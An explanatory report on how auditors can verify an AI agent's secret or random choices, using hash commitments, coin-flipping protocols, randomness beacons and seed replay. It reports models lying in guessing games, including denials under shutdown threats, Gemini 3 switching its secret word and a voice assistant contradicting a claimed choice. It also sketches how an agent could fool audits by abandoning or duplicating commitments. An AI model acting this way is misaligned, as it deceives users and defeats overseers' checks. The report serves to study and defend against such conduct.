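Whether a product keeps private reasoning depends on its software. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that many systems discard the reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default and OpenAI lets developers retain it. Even when the reasoning is kept, the model must write the secret in it. Baldelli and colleagues saw the effect of discarded reasoning in Gemini 3, whose interface displayed a summary of the model's reasoning. In the first turn, the model settled on "GALAXY". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the model named "JUNGLE"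 as the secret in its reasoning and answered no.

A stored secret does not guarantee honest answers either. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play Twenty Questions and write their chosen object in a separate field of every reply. They then ran parallel copies of the game and asked about a different possible object in each copy. When the prompt contained only the rules, no model denied every object. When the prompt said the model would lose if the player identified the object, Gemini-2.5-Flash denied every object in 1.3% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 0.3%. When the prompt threatened shutdown for losing, the shares rose to 27% and 42%. GPT-4o never denied every object in any condition. The measure counts only denials, so it does not distinguish a model that lied about its written choice from one that changed the choice in each copy.

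### How a hash commitment works

An auditor usually cannot read an agent's private memory, but a hash commitment gives them evidence from before the result came out. For example, a company might have an agent select five expense claims on Monday but want to keep the selection secret until the inspection on Friday.

1. The agent's software draws a long random number, called the salt, and joins the selection to it. It then computes h = SHA256(salt, secret), where the secret is the selection. SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose output is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters.
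2. On Monday the agent sends h to the auditor, who records when it arrived. The salt and the selection stay private.
3. On Friday the agent opens the commitment by handing over the salt and the selection.
4. The auditor computes the hash of the two and compares it with h. If they match, the selection is the one the agent fixed on Monday.

A commitment must be hiding, meaning nobody can learn the secret from h before the opening, and binding, meaning the agent cannot find a different secret, with any salt, that produces the same h. No scheme can be both against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but with SHA-256 and a long random salt, breaking either property is far beyond any existing computer.

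The salt matters most when there are few possible secrets. Kocakir and Ugurdag give the example of a game whose secret is a five-digit number with no repeated digits and no leading zero. There are 27,216 such numbers (9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6). Without a salt, a player could hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one gives h. With a 128-bit salt, the player would have to try each number with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts, which would take about 10¹⁹ years per number at a trillion attempts per second.

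The hash can't protect a secret that a player can guess from the model's usual choices. In the Hangman tests, GPT-OSS 120B's most frequent word was "planet", and the 20B version's was "python".

The agent also has to keep the secret and the salt until it opens the commitment. When challenged about its missing word, Gemini 3 offered to restart the game and print a hash of a new word. That would have helped only if the system had somewhere to store the word and code to compute the hash correctly.

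### Five games against a voice assistant

Kocakir and Ugurdag's game is Bulls and Cows. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place, with a plus sign, and how many occur elsewhere in the secret number, with a minus sign. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

In November 2026 they played five games in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's spoken assistant. A program on a laptop kept a list of every number that still fitted all the assistant's answers, drew each new guess at random from it, and read the guess aloud.

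In all five games, the assistant claimed to have picked a number but later contradicted itself. The first contradiction came between the fourth and seventh answers. Until then, its answers narrowed the list of possible numbers about as fast as an honest host's would. In one game, the first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the program guessed it, the assistant scored it +2 instead of declaring a win. When the researchers gave up and asked for the number, the assistant named one in four games, and each contradicted at least four of its own answers. In the remaining game, it said it had forgotten the number.

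Five games on one account are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, but they show that the statement "I have picked a number" can be false in a current product, even when several plausible answers in a row follow it.

### Why consistent answers are not enough

A more capable host could avoid contradictions without ever fixing a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated two such hosts and compared them with an honest one, over 300 games each.

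For each guess, the first host picks a random number that fits its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number, and then forgets it. Games against this host took 5.92 guesses on average, exactly the same as against the honest host. The reason is easier to see in a smaller game, where the secret is a number from 1 to 4 and the player asks whether it is above 2. An honest host that drew its number at random says yes half the time, and so does a host that draws a number only to answer this question. If the answer is yes, the player next asks whether the number is 4, and both hosts again say yes half the time. Every sequence of answers has the same probability with either host, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however many games the auditor observes.

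The second host, which is adversarial, always gives the answer that leaves the most numbers possible, which lengthened games to an average of 8.37 guesses. The number it names at the end also fits all its answers. Over many games, an auditor could notice the unusual length, since only two of the 300 ended before the eighth guess. One long game would not prove that the host is adversarial, because games with the honest host also sometimes took eight guesses.

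A commitment made before the first guess helps distinguish an honest host from one that makes up its answers as it goes. The honest host can open the commitment and show a number that fits every answer. The other host either has no commitment to open or committed to a number it then ignored, which will usually contradict some of its answers. The commitment has to come first because, by the end of the game, either kind of host can hash a number that fits.

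The same applies to the expense claims. An agent could say on Monday that it has chosen five claims but not choose them until Friday. It could behave exactly like an honest agent most weeks, then skip a claim in the one week when it learns that a manager wants that claim left alone.

### The Commit-Score-Reveal protocol

Kocakir and Ugurdag's solution, Commit-Score-Reveal, takes the secret and the scoring away from the language model. At the start of a game, a server draws the number and a 128-bit salt from a cryptographic random number generator. It stores both in a slot that accepts only one entry per game and returns their hash. The model tells the player that it has locked in a number and gives them the hash.

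For each guess, the model calls a scoring function, which uses ordinary code to compare the guess with the stored number and returns a score for the model to pass on. The model has no tool for reading the number, so a player can't persuade it to reveal the number early. When the game ends, the server releases the number and the salt, the player's device checks them against the hash, and the server deletes the stored entry. The player can then recompute every score. This check is necessary because the hash shows only that the number stayed the same, and the model could still have misreported a score.

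A simpler option is to put the number in a hidden message that only the model receives. The model then has a fixed number to work from, but it still has to do the scoring itself and might reveal the number. The player also has no proof that the number was fixed at the start. Kocakir and Ugurdag did not repeat their voice games with Commit-Score-Reveal in place, so their case for it is based on how the protocol works.

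One suggestion for voice conversations is to speak only the first few characters of the hash and show the rest in the app. A player who notes only eight characters gets much weaker protection. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so a dishonest host could switch to a different number and, within minutes, find a salt that produces the same eight characters.

### A fixed value need not be random

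A commitment proves that the agent or operator held a value at a certain time, but not how they obtained it. An operator who wants claim 17 in the sample can redraw until it comes up, or select all five claims by hand, and then commit to that selection. In either case, the commitment opens correctly on Friday.

In Commit-Score-Reveal, too, the player can verify that the server did not change the number but has to trust that the server drew it at random. A commitment can also fix a program in advance, but showing that this program produced the result requires a further proof.

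### Flipping a coin by telephone

If the agent and the auditor both contribute to the draw, neither has to trust the other's randomness. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) introduced the idea with a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. If Bob flips a coin and announces that Alice has lost, she has no reason to believe him.

In the simplest version, Alice chooses a whole number and sends Bob a commitment to it. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even. Alice then opens the commitment, and the result is heads if Bob guessed right and tails if he guessed wrong. If an agent takes Alice's part and always chooses an odd number, an auditor who guesses by tossing a real coin still has a 50% chance of being right each time. Hiding prevents the auditor from fitting the guess to the number, and binding prevents the agent from changing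 the number after hearing the guess. The result is fair if at least one of them chooses at random.

Blum doubted that a suitable commitment of this kind was easy to find, because a function can be hard to reverse and still reveal whether its input is odd, so he used squares instead. Bob multiplies two large primes and sends Alice the product n. Alice picks a number, squares it, and sends the remainder after division by n. If n = 21, she might pick 2 and send 4. The numbers 2, 5, 16 and 19 all give 4, and a quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol sorts them into two groups, 2 and 19 in one and 5 and 16 in the other. Bob has to guess which group Alice's number came from, and no amount of computing power can help him because the 4 fits both groups equally well.

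Alice could cheat by claiming to have picked 5, but only if she knew a number from the other group. Anyone who knows one number from each group can factor n, because the difference between them shares a factor with n. Here 5 − 2 = 3, and 21 = 3 × 7. Blum used 80-digit primes, which made factoring n infeasible at the time. He assumed the factors would stay secret for no more than five years, so he set a five-year limit on disputes.

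Bob can give Alice a sequence of 80 random bits by repeating the exchange. She knows the sequence at once, while Bob learns it only when she opens her commitments. An auditor could use this to make an agent work with random numbers that the auditor cannot see in advance. But the auditor has to take part before the draw, and the exchange proves nothing to an outsider who suspects the two of working together.

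### Quitting after seeing the result

The agent in this exchange learns the result as soon as the auditor guesses. If it doesn't like the result, it can report a crash and never open the commitment. If the auditor agrees to start again whenever this happens, the agent's preferred result comes up 75% of the time with one restart allowed and 87.5% with two.

In Blum's solution, the parties sign their messages, and if either refuses to finish, a judge demands the messages and enforces completion. Moran, Naor and Segev (2015) explain in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that without a judge, the protocol guarantees a fair result only if nobody quits early. The honest party can label the other a cheater and stop, but then has no result. This may be enough for an audit, since a failure to open the commitment is itself a warning sign. It is less useful if the company still needs a result, or if a network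 failure looks the same as a refusal.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered a stricter requirement, under which the honest party must always end up with a result, even if the other quits. He proved that no two-party protocol can then be perfectly fair. Suppose that two honest parties always agree on the result, and that the protocol has r rounds, each with one message in either direction. One party can then shift the probability of some result away from 50% by at least

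1 / (8r + 2)

That is 10 percentage points for one round, 1.2 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred.

In the proof, each party always has a fallback result, which it would announce if the other quit at that moment. Before the parties exchange any messages, their fallbacks are independent, so two fair ones agree only half the time. By the end they always agree, so some message must make agreement noticeably more likely. A party that has just computed its fallback at that point can bias the other's result by continuing if the fallback is the result it wants and quitting if it isn't. Cleve lists 4r + 1 such quitting strategies and shows that their average bias is at least the amount in the formula, so at least one achieves it. The cheater doesn't have to break any cryptography, so stronger commitments would not help.

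Adding rounds can reduce how much a party biases the result by quitting. In a protocol that Cleve also describes, the parties flip many coins and take the majority, so a party that quits can influence the outcome only if the count is close. The possible bias is proportional to 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. More than twenty years later, Moran and colleagues designed a protocol that limits the bias to about 1/(4r), roughly twice Cleve's minimum. It hides the round in which the result becomes fixed. A cheater gains nothing by quitting before that round, having learned nothing about the result, and can't change the result by quitting afterwards.

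A randomness beacon avoids the problem in a different way, because everyone sees its value at the same time.

### Opening one commitment out of several

An agent can control a coin flip by committing to heads in one message and tails in another, then opening whichever suits it. The opened commitment passes every check, and nobody can tell from the hashes that the two contradict each other, because each hides its content. For the expense claims, a computer could produce commitments to all 658,008 possible selections within seconds. If the agent sent them to different people or posted them in different places, it could later present any of them as its choice.

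In Blum's protocol, the signed messages repeat Bob's number n and the squares Alice sent, so that a court can tell which of several transactions they belong to. Commit-Score-Reveal similarly ties each stored number to one conversation and one game. These labels stop an agent from presenting a commitment made for one draw as if it belonged to another.

A label does not stop the agent from making a second commitment for the same draw and showing it to somebody else. The auditor has to know that the commitment they hold is the only one that counts, for instance because everyone agreed beforehand that the agent would send one hash to one place. The auditor also has to check for abandoned draws. An agent that starts twenty games and finishes one leaves nineteen unopened hashes, but a player who sees only the finished game will find nothing wrong.

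## Drawing from a public source of randomness

A commitment fixes a selection early but does not show that it was made at random. A public source of randomness can provide that evidence, provided everyone knows in advance how its next value will decide the outcome. The company with the 40 expense claims could publish the numbered list on Monday, with a rule for turning a number into five claims, and announce that it will use the number a certain public service issues at noon on Friday. The auditor can then look up the number, apply the rule, and compare the result with the five claims the agent reports. This works for a single draw, and the auditor doesn't have to take part.

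Michael Rabin proposed such a service in *Transaction protection by beacons* (1983) for deals over electronic mail, such as signing a contract when neither side wants to sign first. These deals are provably impossible without a trusted intermediary, but Rabin showed that a beacon emitting random integers makes them possible with only a small chance of cheating. A beacon needs less trust than an ordinary intermediary because it broadcasts the same numbers to everyone and has no part in any deal.

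In *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, Bonneau (2025) describes an ideal beacon as one that frequently publishes uniformly random values, which are the same for everyone and which an attacker can't predict, manipulate or block. A company that could predict Friday's number could order Monday's list so that claim 17 isn't selected. If it could block a value after seeing it, it could force a new draw whenever it disliked the result. If two auditors could receive different numbers for the same moment, the company could show each of them whichever number fitted its selection.

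### Three working beacons

The simplest beacon is one trusted machine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs such a beacon, which publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each value combines the output of at least two separate generators. NIST numbers, dates and signs every value and includes the hash of the previous one. If NIST later altered an old value, the hash in the next one would no longer match, and anyone with a copy could notice.

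The chain of hashes protects past values but not future ones. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) notes that the owner of such a machine, or anyone who breaks into it, can influence or predict what it will publish. The paper considers this design secure enough for many purposes, while Bonneau writes that centralised beacons offer no verifiability at all. The weakness matters more when the government audits people it may have a grudge against than when a company checks expense claims, which a US agency has little reason to care about. When NIST last updated the service's page, in February 2025, it still called the service a prototype and a beta version. The technical reference was also still a draft, although NIST had planned to finish it in 2022.

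drand, which started in 2019, has no single owner. The League of Entropy, which drand's *Join us as a partner!* describes as a coalition of 15 independent organisations, runs it with a threshold scheme. Such a scheme splits a secret key so that a certain number of holders can use it together, while a smaller group learns nothing. In a toy version with a threshold of two, the key is 7 and the shares are points on the line 7 + 3x. One holder gets the value at x = 1, which is 10, another gets 13 and a third gets 16. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and read off 7 at x = 0, but a single point fits every possible key.

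In drand, the shares are held by computers called nodes, which create them jointly and never assemble the key. In each round, every node uses its share to sign the round number (the oldest network also includes the previous signature in what is signed). Once enough nodes have signed, their partial signatures can be combined into a full signature, and its hash is the random value. Each round has only one valid full signature, so the value is the same whichever nodes respond.

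Bonneau counted 20 nodes in March 2025, 11 of which had to sign each value. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls fewer nodes than the threshold cannot work out future values. One who controls enough nodes can compute every future value but cannot change them. Predicting the value would be enough to rig the draw of expense claims, since the company could order its list to suit it. If some organisations run more than one node, fewer than 11 organisations would have to collude. An attacker can also see a value early and delay its release by knocking about half the nodes offline and holding back the last signature needed. If too many nodes go offline, the output stops.

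According to drand's documentation, the default network issues a value every 30 seconds, and two others, quicknet and evmnet, do so every 3 seconds. On 28 February 2026 drand's status page showed 100% uptime for the previous 90 days, but there were problems in earlier years. In July 2020 the operators took the main network down and drand (2020) announced a restart from scratch. In December 2020 a bug stopped an attempt to bring in new nodes, although the network continued to issue random values, according to drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020). The League also voted to close a whole network and replace it with one that used a standard-compliant signature function, as described in drand's *fastnet to be sunset*. An auditor who names a drand round months ahead therefore has to say what happens if the network is no longer running by then.

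The third beacon, CURBy, takes its randomness from quantum measurements. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in June 2025) describes how it works. A laser at NIST produces pairs of entangled photons and sends one photon from each pair to each of two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons travel, each station randomly picks one of two angles for measuring its photon. Both stations record their results before even light could carry one station's choice to the other. Over many pairs, the results match more closely than they could if they had been settled in advance, so nobody could have known them all beforehand.

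Each run makes 15 million such trials in about a minute. The raw results are unpredictable but uneven, so computers at the University of Colorado condense them into 512 nearly uniform bits, using a value from drand as a seed. The university publishes its analysis settings before NIST takes the data, and NIST publishes a hash of the data before drand releases the seed. All the parties record their steps in hash chains that include each other's hashes, so one party can't secretly change its own past records.

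CURBy's users still have to trust that the timing and distance measurements are accurate, that the choice of angles is independent of the rest of the equipment, and that the recording devices are secure and record the results faithfully. NIST's project page describes experiments of this kind as giving assurance to the people who operate them. An outsider can check the order of the steps and the arithmetic, but not that the published data came from real photons.

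| | NIST | drand | CURBy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it produces values | Several generators at one institute | Threshold signatures by many nodes | Photon measurements, condensed with a drand value |
| Interval | 60 seconds | 30 seconds, or 3 on two networks | Usually 3.5 to 5.5 minutes |
| What users have to trust | NIST | That fewer nodes than the threshold collude | NIST's measuring equipment and the records of several parties |
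| Reported reliability | No uptime figure on the service page | 100% over 90 days to February 2026 | 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded in the first 40 days |

The CURBy experiment ran for only about 17 hours a day during those 40 days because the detectors need regular cooling cycles, so once a day a request took about seven hours to fulfil. For a rule that uses CURBy, it would be better to specify the first value after noon than the value at noon.

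### The selection procedure in RFC 3797

People can also hold a verifiable draw without a dedicated beacon. Each year the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, randomly selects ten volunteers as voting members of the committee that nominates its leaders. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), also known as RFC 3797, sets out a procedure for this selection that anyone can check.

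1. The administrator publishes the list of eligible volunteers early enough to settle disputes about who belongs on it.
2. The administrator numbers the list and publishes the exact algorithm and the future sources of randomness, such as particular lottery drawings.
3. Everyone waits for the sources to produce their values.
4. The administrator runs the algorithm and publishes the values and the result.
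5. Anyone can repeat the calculation, with about a week to object.

Eastlake works through an invented example with 25 volunteers. The sources are a four-digit lottery number, the winning horses at a racetrack and the six numbers of a second lottery. They produce 9319, then 2, 5, 12, 8 and 10, then 9, 18, 26, 34, 41 and 45. The algorithm sorts the numbers within each source, because reports of the same lottery sometimes list them in the order drawn and sometimes by size. It then joins everything into one string:

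9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./

Next, the algorithm puts a counter before and after the string and applies MD5, an older hash function. With the counter at 0, the result is a 128-bit number that begins 990DD0A5 in hexadecimal. Dividing it by 25, the number of names on the list, leaves a remainder of 16. The algorithm adds one and selects number 17, Lee. The next hash leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 24, the number of names left, which selects Doc, number 7. Mary, number 2, is third. The fourth hash leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 22, which selects the 14th remaining name, Charity, number 16 on the original list. The calculation can continue past ten names to provide substitutes, the first of whom is Sloth.

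The sources must supply enough randomness for the number of possible outcomes. Selecting ten people from 25 takes about 22 random bits, and selecting five claims from 40 takes about 20. A four-digit lottery number supplies only about 13, so alone it can produce at most 10,000 of the 658,008 possible sets of claims. Hashing the number makes the result look more random but adds no new possibilities.

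RFC 3797 received an errata notice in July 2022, according to its IETF history. Eastlake (2024), a draft revision with the same title, adds an optional method for holding several rounds of selection, in which people selected earlier can start the later rounds. The draft would replace RFC 3797 if approved, but it was still a working document in June 2024.

### Late choices and biased conversions

The procedure fails if someone chooses the source after seeing its value. drand's fast networks each issue 28,800 values a day. An operator who waits until the evening to say which value counted needs to try eight on average, or 24 seconds of output, to get claim 17 into the sample. Every value is genuine and the calculation is correct, so the auditor can detect this only by asking when the operator named the value.

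A late change to the list has a similar effect. In Eastlake's example, suppose the administrator learns after the draw that the last volunteer, number 25, was ineligible, and deletes the name. The first division is now by 24 instead of 25, and the same hash selects Longsuffering instead of Lee. Deleting John from the top of the list would select Chastity. An administrator could therefore influence who gets onto the committee by choosing which doubtful names to delete. Eastlake recommends leaving doubtful names on the published list and never renumbering it. If the draw selects an ineligible person, the administrator skips that name and runs the algorithm one step further, which leaves the other selections unchanged.

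Vague wording in the published rule gives the administrator another late choice. Eastlake warns against using stock prices and trading volumes because trading can be suspended, companies can merge, and exchanges can change how they report the figures. If an exchange switched from publishing volumes in thousands to publishing them in hundreds, for example, someone would have to decide how to round. The values would already be public, so the administrator could see which result each interpretation would give. For this reason, Eastlake also wants the rule to cover cancelled and delayed sources, and recommends using at most three or four sources.

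When a draw uses several sources, their order matters too. If the earlier sources have already supplied most of the randomness, someone with even a little influence over the last source can calculate which of its possible values would suit them. Eastlake therefore wants the last source to be strong, such as a government lottery. The same problem arises when an auditor combines two beacons, because the operator of the slower one can see the other's value first. NIST's design has the operator commit to the random input in advance, so that users can safely combine the beacon with others.

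Even a perfectly random number can give a biased choice. Suppose a program picks one of 40 claims by taking a random byte, a number from 0 to 255, and using the remainder after division by 40. The numbers from 0 to 239 cover each claim six times, but the last 16 numbers give claims 0 to 15 one extra chance each. Those claims are 17% more likely to be picked than the others, and an employee who knows this can submit a dubious claim later in the list. The program can avoid the bias by discarding any byte above 239 and taking another. Much larger random numbers, such as the 128-bit hashes in RFC 3797, make the bias far too small to matter.

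### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function lets someone with a secret key turn any input into a random-looking output and prove that the output is correct. Anyone with the public key can check the proof, and only one output for each input will pass. Nobody can predict the output for a new input without the secret key. RFC 9381, which the Internet Research Task Force published in 2023, specifies several versions.

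One version uses RSA, a long-established signature method. In a toy example, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. If the input hashes to 5, the key holder raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the proof. The hash of the proof is the random output. To check the proof, the auditor cubes 14, divides by 33 and confirms that the remainder is 5. No other number from 0 to 32 passes this check. Finding 14 is easy for someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers too large for anyone to factor.

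If a beacon has a single owner who publishes random numbers, the owner can draw several and publish its favourite. A verifiable random function prevents this by requiring the owner to apply a fixed key to the round number, which produces only one valid value. The owner could still compute future values in advance, so drand divides the key among its nodes. Bonneau describes drand's design as a verifiable random function with a shared key.

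This protection works only if the key is fixed before anyone knows the input, since an operator could otherwise try keys until one gives the output they want. The protection also doesn't force the key holder to publish the output. On the Ethereum blockchain, the participant who proposes the next block can either contribute such a value to the shared randomness or withhold it and lose the reward for the block. Bonneau cites a 2024 analysis by Alpturer and Weinberg that found withholding can be profitable.

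### Verifiable delay functions

A beacon can also combine contributions from many people, but then the last contributor has an advantage. Suppose three people each name a number, and the remainder when the sum is divided by 40 selects one of 40 claims. If the third person hears the other two numbers first, they can select any claim. Hashing the numbers instead of adding them helps little, because the third person needs only about 40 attempts to get a particular claim. Having everyone commit to a number before any are revealed would prevent this, but a participant who dislikes the result can still refuse to reveal theirs.

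*Public randomness and randomness beacons*, from a16z crypto, explains Unicorn, a different solution that Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski proposed in 2015. The participants publish their numbers, and the beacon runs a slow calculation on the combined numbers. If contributions close after ten minutes and the calculation takes an hour, the last contributor has to choose a number without knowing how it will affect the result. The result is then random if at least one participant chose at random.

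The modern form of this calculation is a verifiable delay function, which is slow to compute but quick to check. A common method is to square a number repeatedly, each time dividing by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. Starting from 2 with a divisor of 77 gives 4, 16, 25 and 9. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. A real function performs an enormous number of steps and produces a short proof that others can use to check the result. Anyone who knows the factors of the divisor, here 7 and 11, can take a shortcut, so the delay is reliable only if nobody knows them. Chia, a blockchain launched in 2021, does its squarings in a different mathematical structure called a class group.

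Delay functions also get around Cleve's limit on fair coin flipping, because a cheating party can no longer work out the result in time to decide whether to quit. Bonneau and three colleagues proved in 2025 that some form of delay is necessary if most participants may be dishonest. However, users must wait longer for each value, and the protection fails if an attacker's hardware is fast enough to compute the function before contributions close.

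*High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) applies the idea to market prices, which traders can influence. Its beacon collects data during a fixed window, hashes it, runs a delay function on the hash and hashes the output. The second hash is needed because the delay function's output is unpredictable but not uniformly distributed. According to the paper, no fixed formula without a delay can extract uniform randomness from a source if an attacker can adjust its later parts after seeing earlier ones.

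### Beacons in AI evaluation

There are few published examples of AI agents drawing from a randomness beacon. The closest work concerns tests for AI models. A company may need to convince outsiders that its test questions are good without publishing them all, because future models could train on the published ones. It can publish a sample, but outsiders cannot tell whether it picked the best questions.

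*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a system that uses drand to choose the sample. The company first makes a salted hash of every question, signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers. The signed list includes the number of the current drand round, and the value from two rounds later determines which questions to reveal. Since quicknet issues a value every three seconds, the company learns the selection three to six seconds after signing. A server that receives the list less than a second before the selection round must reject it. Each server that accepts the list signs a receipt, and the auditor can use the receipts to check the whole draw without contacting anyone.

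Naming the round in the signed list also ensures that all the servers use the same one. In 630 trials with three local servers and the live beacon, the servers accepted 807 submissions, all of which used the right round. Many of the other submissions failed because the researchers had deliberately sent them late. Karamuk and colleagues have not yet shown how the system performs when separate institutions run the servers.

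The company could still register several versions of the list and reveal only the one with the luckiest draw. Suppose ten of its 1,000 questions are flawed and each draw reveals 100. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all ten, but with five secret attempts, the chance that at least one draw misses them all rises to 88%. NoCherry therefore lets the auditor name the audit in advance, and an honest server accepts only one list under that name. Because the company sees the result first, it could blame a technical fault for a draw it wants to abandon, so the auditor also asks the servers afterwards what they registered. If the company can't provide complete evidence for the registered list, it fails the audit. This rule is strict, since a real server failure can also cause the company to fail.

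Even a perfect draw from the list is much more likely to find widespread problems than rare ones. If NoCherry reveals a tenth of the questions, it has a more than 99% chance of selecting at least one flawed question when fifty are flawed, but only a 10% chance when one is. The draw also can't show that the list was complete. If a company removes an awkward expense claim before publishing the list, the draw can't select that claim.

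*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for choosing test cases that several auditors can reuse. The parties first fix the model, the program that generates the cases and the rules for scoring. They then wait for a public value, such as a lottery result, and use it as the program's random input. This works only if no participant has a feasible and worthwhile way to influence the lottery once the model is fixed.

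### Whether the agent uses the value

Experiments with random numbers from outside a model give some idea of how an agent would treat a beacon value. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told models to select about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. Each request had a long identifier. GPT-6 Sol selected 0.89% of 1,008 requests, but it appeared to treat the identifier as a number and select the request if that number fell in the lowest 1% of the range. In a second batch of 1,008, it selected 17 of the 18 requests below that limit and none of the other 990. A sender who knew the rule and controlled the identifier could avoid review, even though the overall rate looked right.

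The behaviour changed when Ezaki and colleagues added a field called "random_draw" to each request, without explaining how to use it. Four models followed the number in 383 of 384 answers. In a larger test, only six of 1,008 requests had a number below 1%. Every model selected all six, and none selected more than four others. The researchers conclude that trusted code should generate the randomness and give the model a fresh number for each decision. Six cases are too few to show how reliable the models would be in regular use.

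These results are more encouraging than those of the earlier clock experiment, in which GPT-5.5 often chose how to interpret the time after seeing it. This may be because a number between 0 and 1 has an obvious meaning when the target is 1%, and because the models had no apparent reason to prefer one customer request over another. An agent that does care about the outcome may be less likely to follow the draw.

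A published value lets the auditor calculate what the agent should have chosen, but a match doesn't always show that the agent used the value. If a beacon value decides between two options, an agent that ignores it and follows its own preference will still match half the time. If the value selects five claims from 40, the probability of an accidental match is 1 in 658,008, so the auditor can be confident that the reported selection came from the draw. The agent could still report the right five claims and then inspect others, and only a record of its later actions would reveal that.

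## Replaying a draw from its logged seed

When a public source supplies the randomness, anyone can look up the value and repeat the calculation. If an agent uses its own generator, logging the seed makes the result almost as easy to repeat. The auditor then replays the draw by rerunning the computation from its recorded inputs and seed to see whether the result matches.

Suppose the agent uses the earlier toy generator (multiply by 21, add 7, keep the remainder after division by 40). It logs seed 12 and reports claims 19, 6, 13, 0 and 7. The auditor starts from 12, applies the rule five times and gets the same five numbers. If the agent had replaced claim 7 with claim 8, the fifth number would not have matched.

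The auditor needs more than the seed, and a gap or error in any of these log entries can spoil the replay:

| Log entry | Effect of a gap or error |
|---|---|
| Seed | Starting from 30 gives 37, 24, 31, 18, 25 |
| Generator | Adding 9 at each step instead of 7 gives 21, 10, 19, 8, 17 |
| Software version | Another version may turn the same numbers into different choices |
| Input order | The numbers match, but position 19 holds a different claim |
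| Values already used | If the program had already taken one number, the draw gives 6, 13, 0, 7, 34 |

The software version matters even for common tools. Python's developers promise that later versions will produce the same basic sequence from a given seed, but they don't promise this for most of the functions built on that sequence, such as the one that picks a sample from a list.

Other software can also change the generator's state without the programmer noticing. According to *Reproducibility*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a widely used program that runs open models, one setting changes the random state of the code that loads the model. The default seed is 0, so a script that picks claims right after loading a model with this setting could pick the same ones every time.

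As with a beacon value, a match on all five claims is strong evidence that the reported set came from the logged seed. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the agent may have reported something other than the draw, or the log may omit random values that the program used earlier. The auditor can test the second explanation by replaying the draw after skipping one value, then two, and so on. Even after 1,000 attempts, the chance of an accidental match is about 0.15%. This search can't verify a coin flip, because about half of all starting points give the reported result.

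### Why the same seed can give a different reply

An agent can also pick the claims by writing five numbers itself. The draw then happens in the software that samples the model's tokens. A seed fixes the random part of that sampling, but to replay the draw, the auditor also needs the same logits, which can change slightly between runs.

The changes come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, gives an example in which eight numbers have 102 different sums, depending on the order.

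A language model's reply to the same request can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, the server processes requests together in groups called batches, and the batch size varies. The arithmetic runs in small programs, or kernels, which may split a long sum differently when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this matters more than a commonly cited cause, that graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions at once and may finish them in a varying order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

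To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness. It still got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The model generates each token from the text before it, so one small difference can lead to many more.

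Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six image-generation models in *Reproducible by Seed?*. Repeating a run with the same prompt, seed, batch and GPU always produced a bit-for-bit identical image. When they moved a request that had run alone into a batch with others, most models produced a different image. All 100 of Emu3.5's images changed in the largest test, while none of HiDream-O1's changed at two of its three precision settings. For one model, switching to another type of GPU had about as large an effect as changing the batch. A log for replaying a model's own choice therefore also needs to record the hardware, numerical precision and batch composition, unless the software gives the same result in any batch.

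### Software that gives repeatable results

Thinking Machines Lab solved this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The kernels were also slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short replies in a separate test with a smaller model.

Developers of open-source software soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another program that runs open models. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode gave 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode gave one. Users can set a seed for each request, so the deterministic mode also works at temperatures above 0. It was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.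 vLLM has a similar mode, which is still in beta according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. Even in this mode, vLLM offers reproducibility only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

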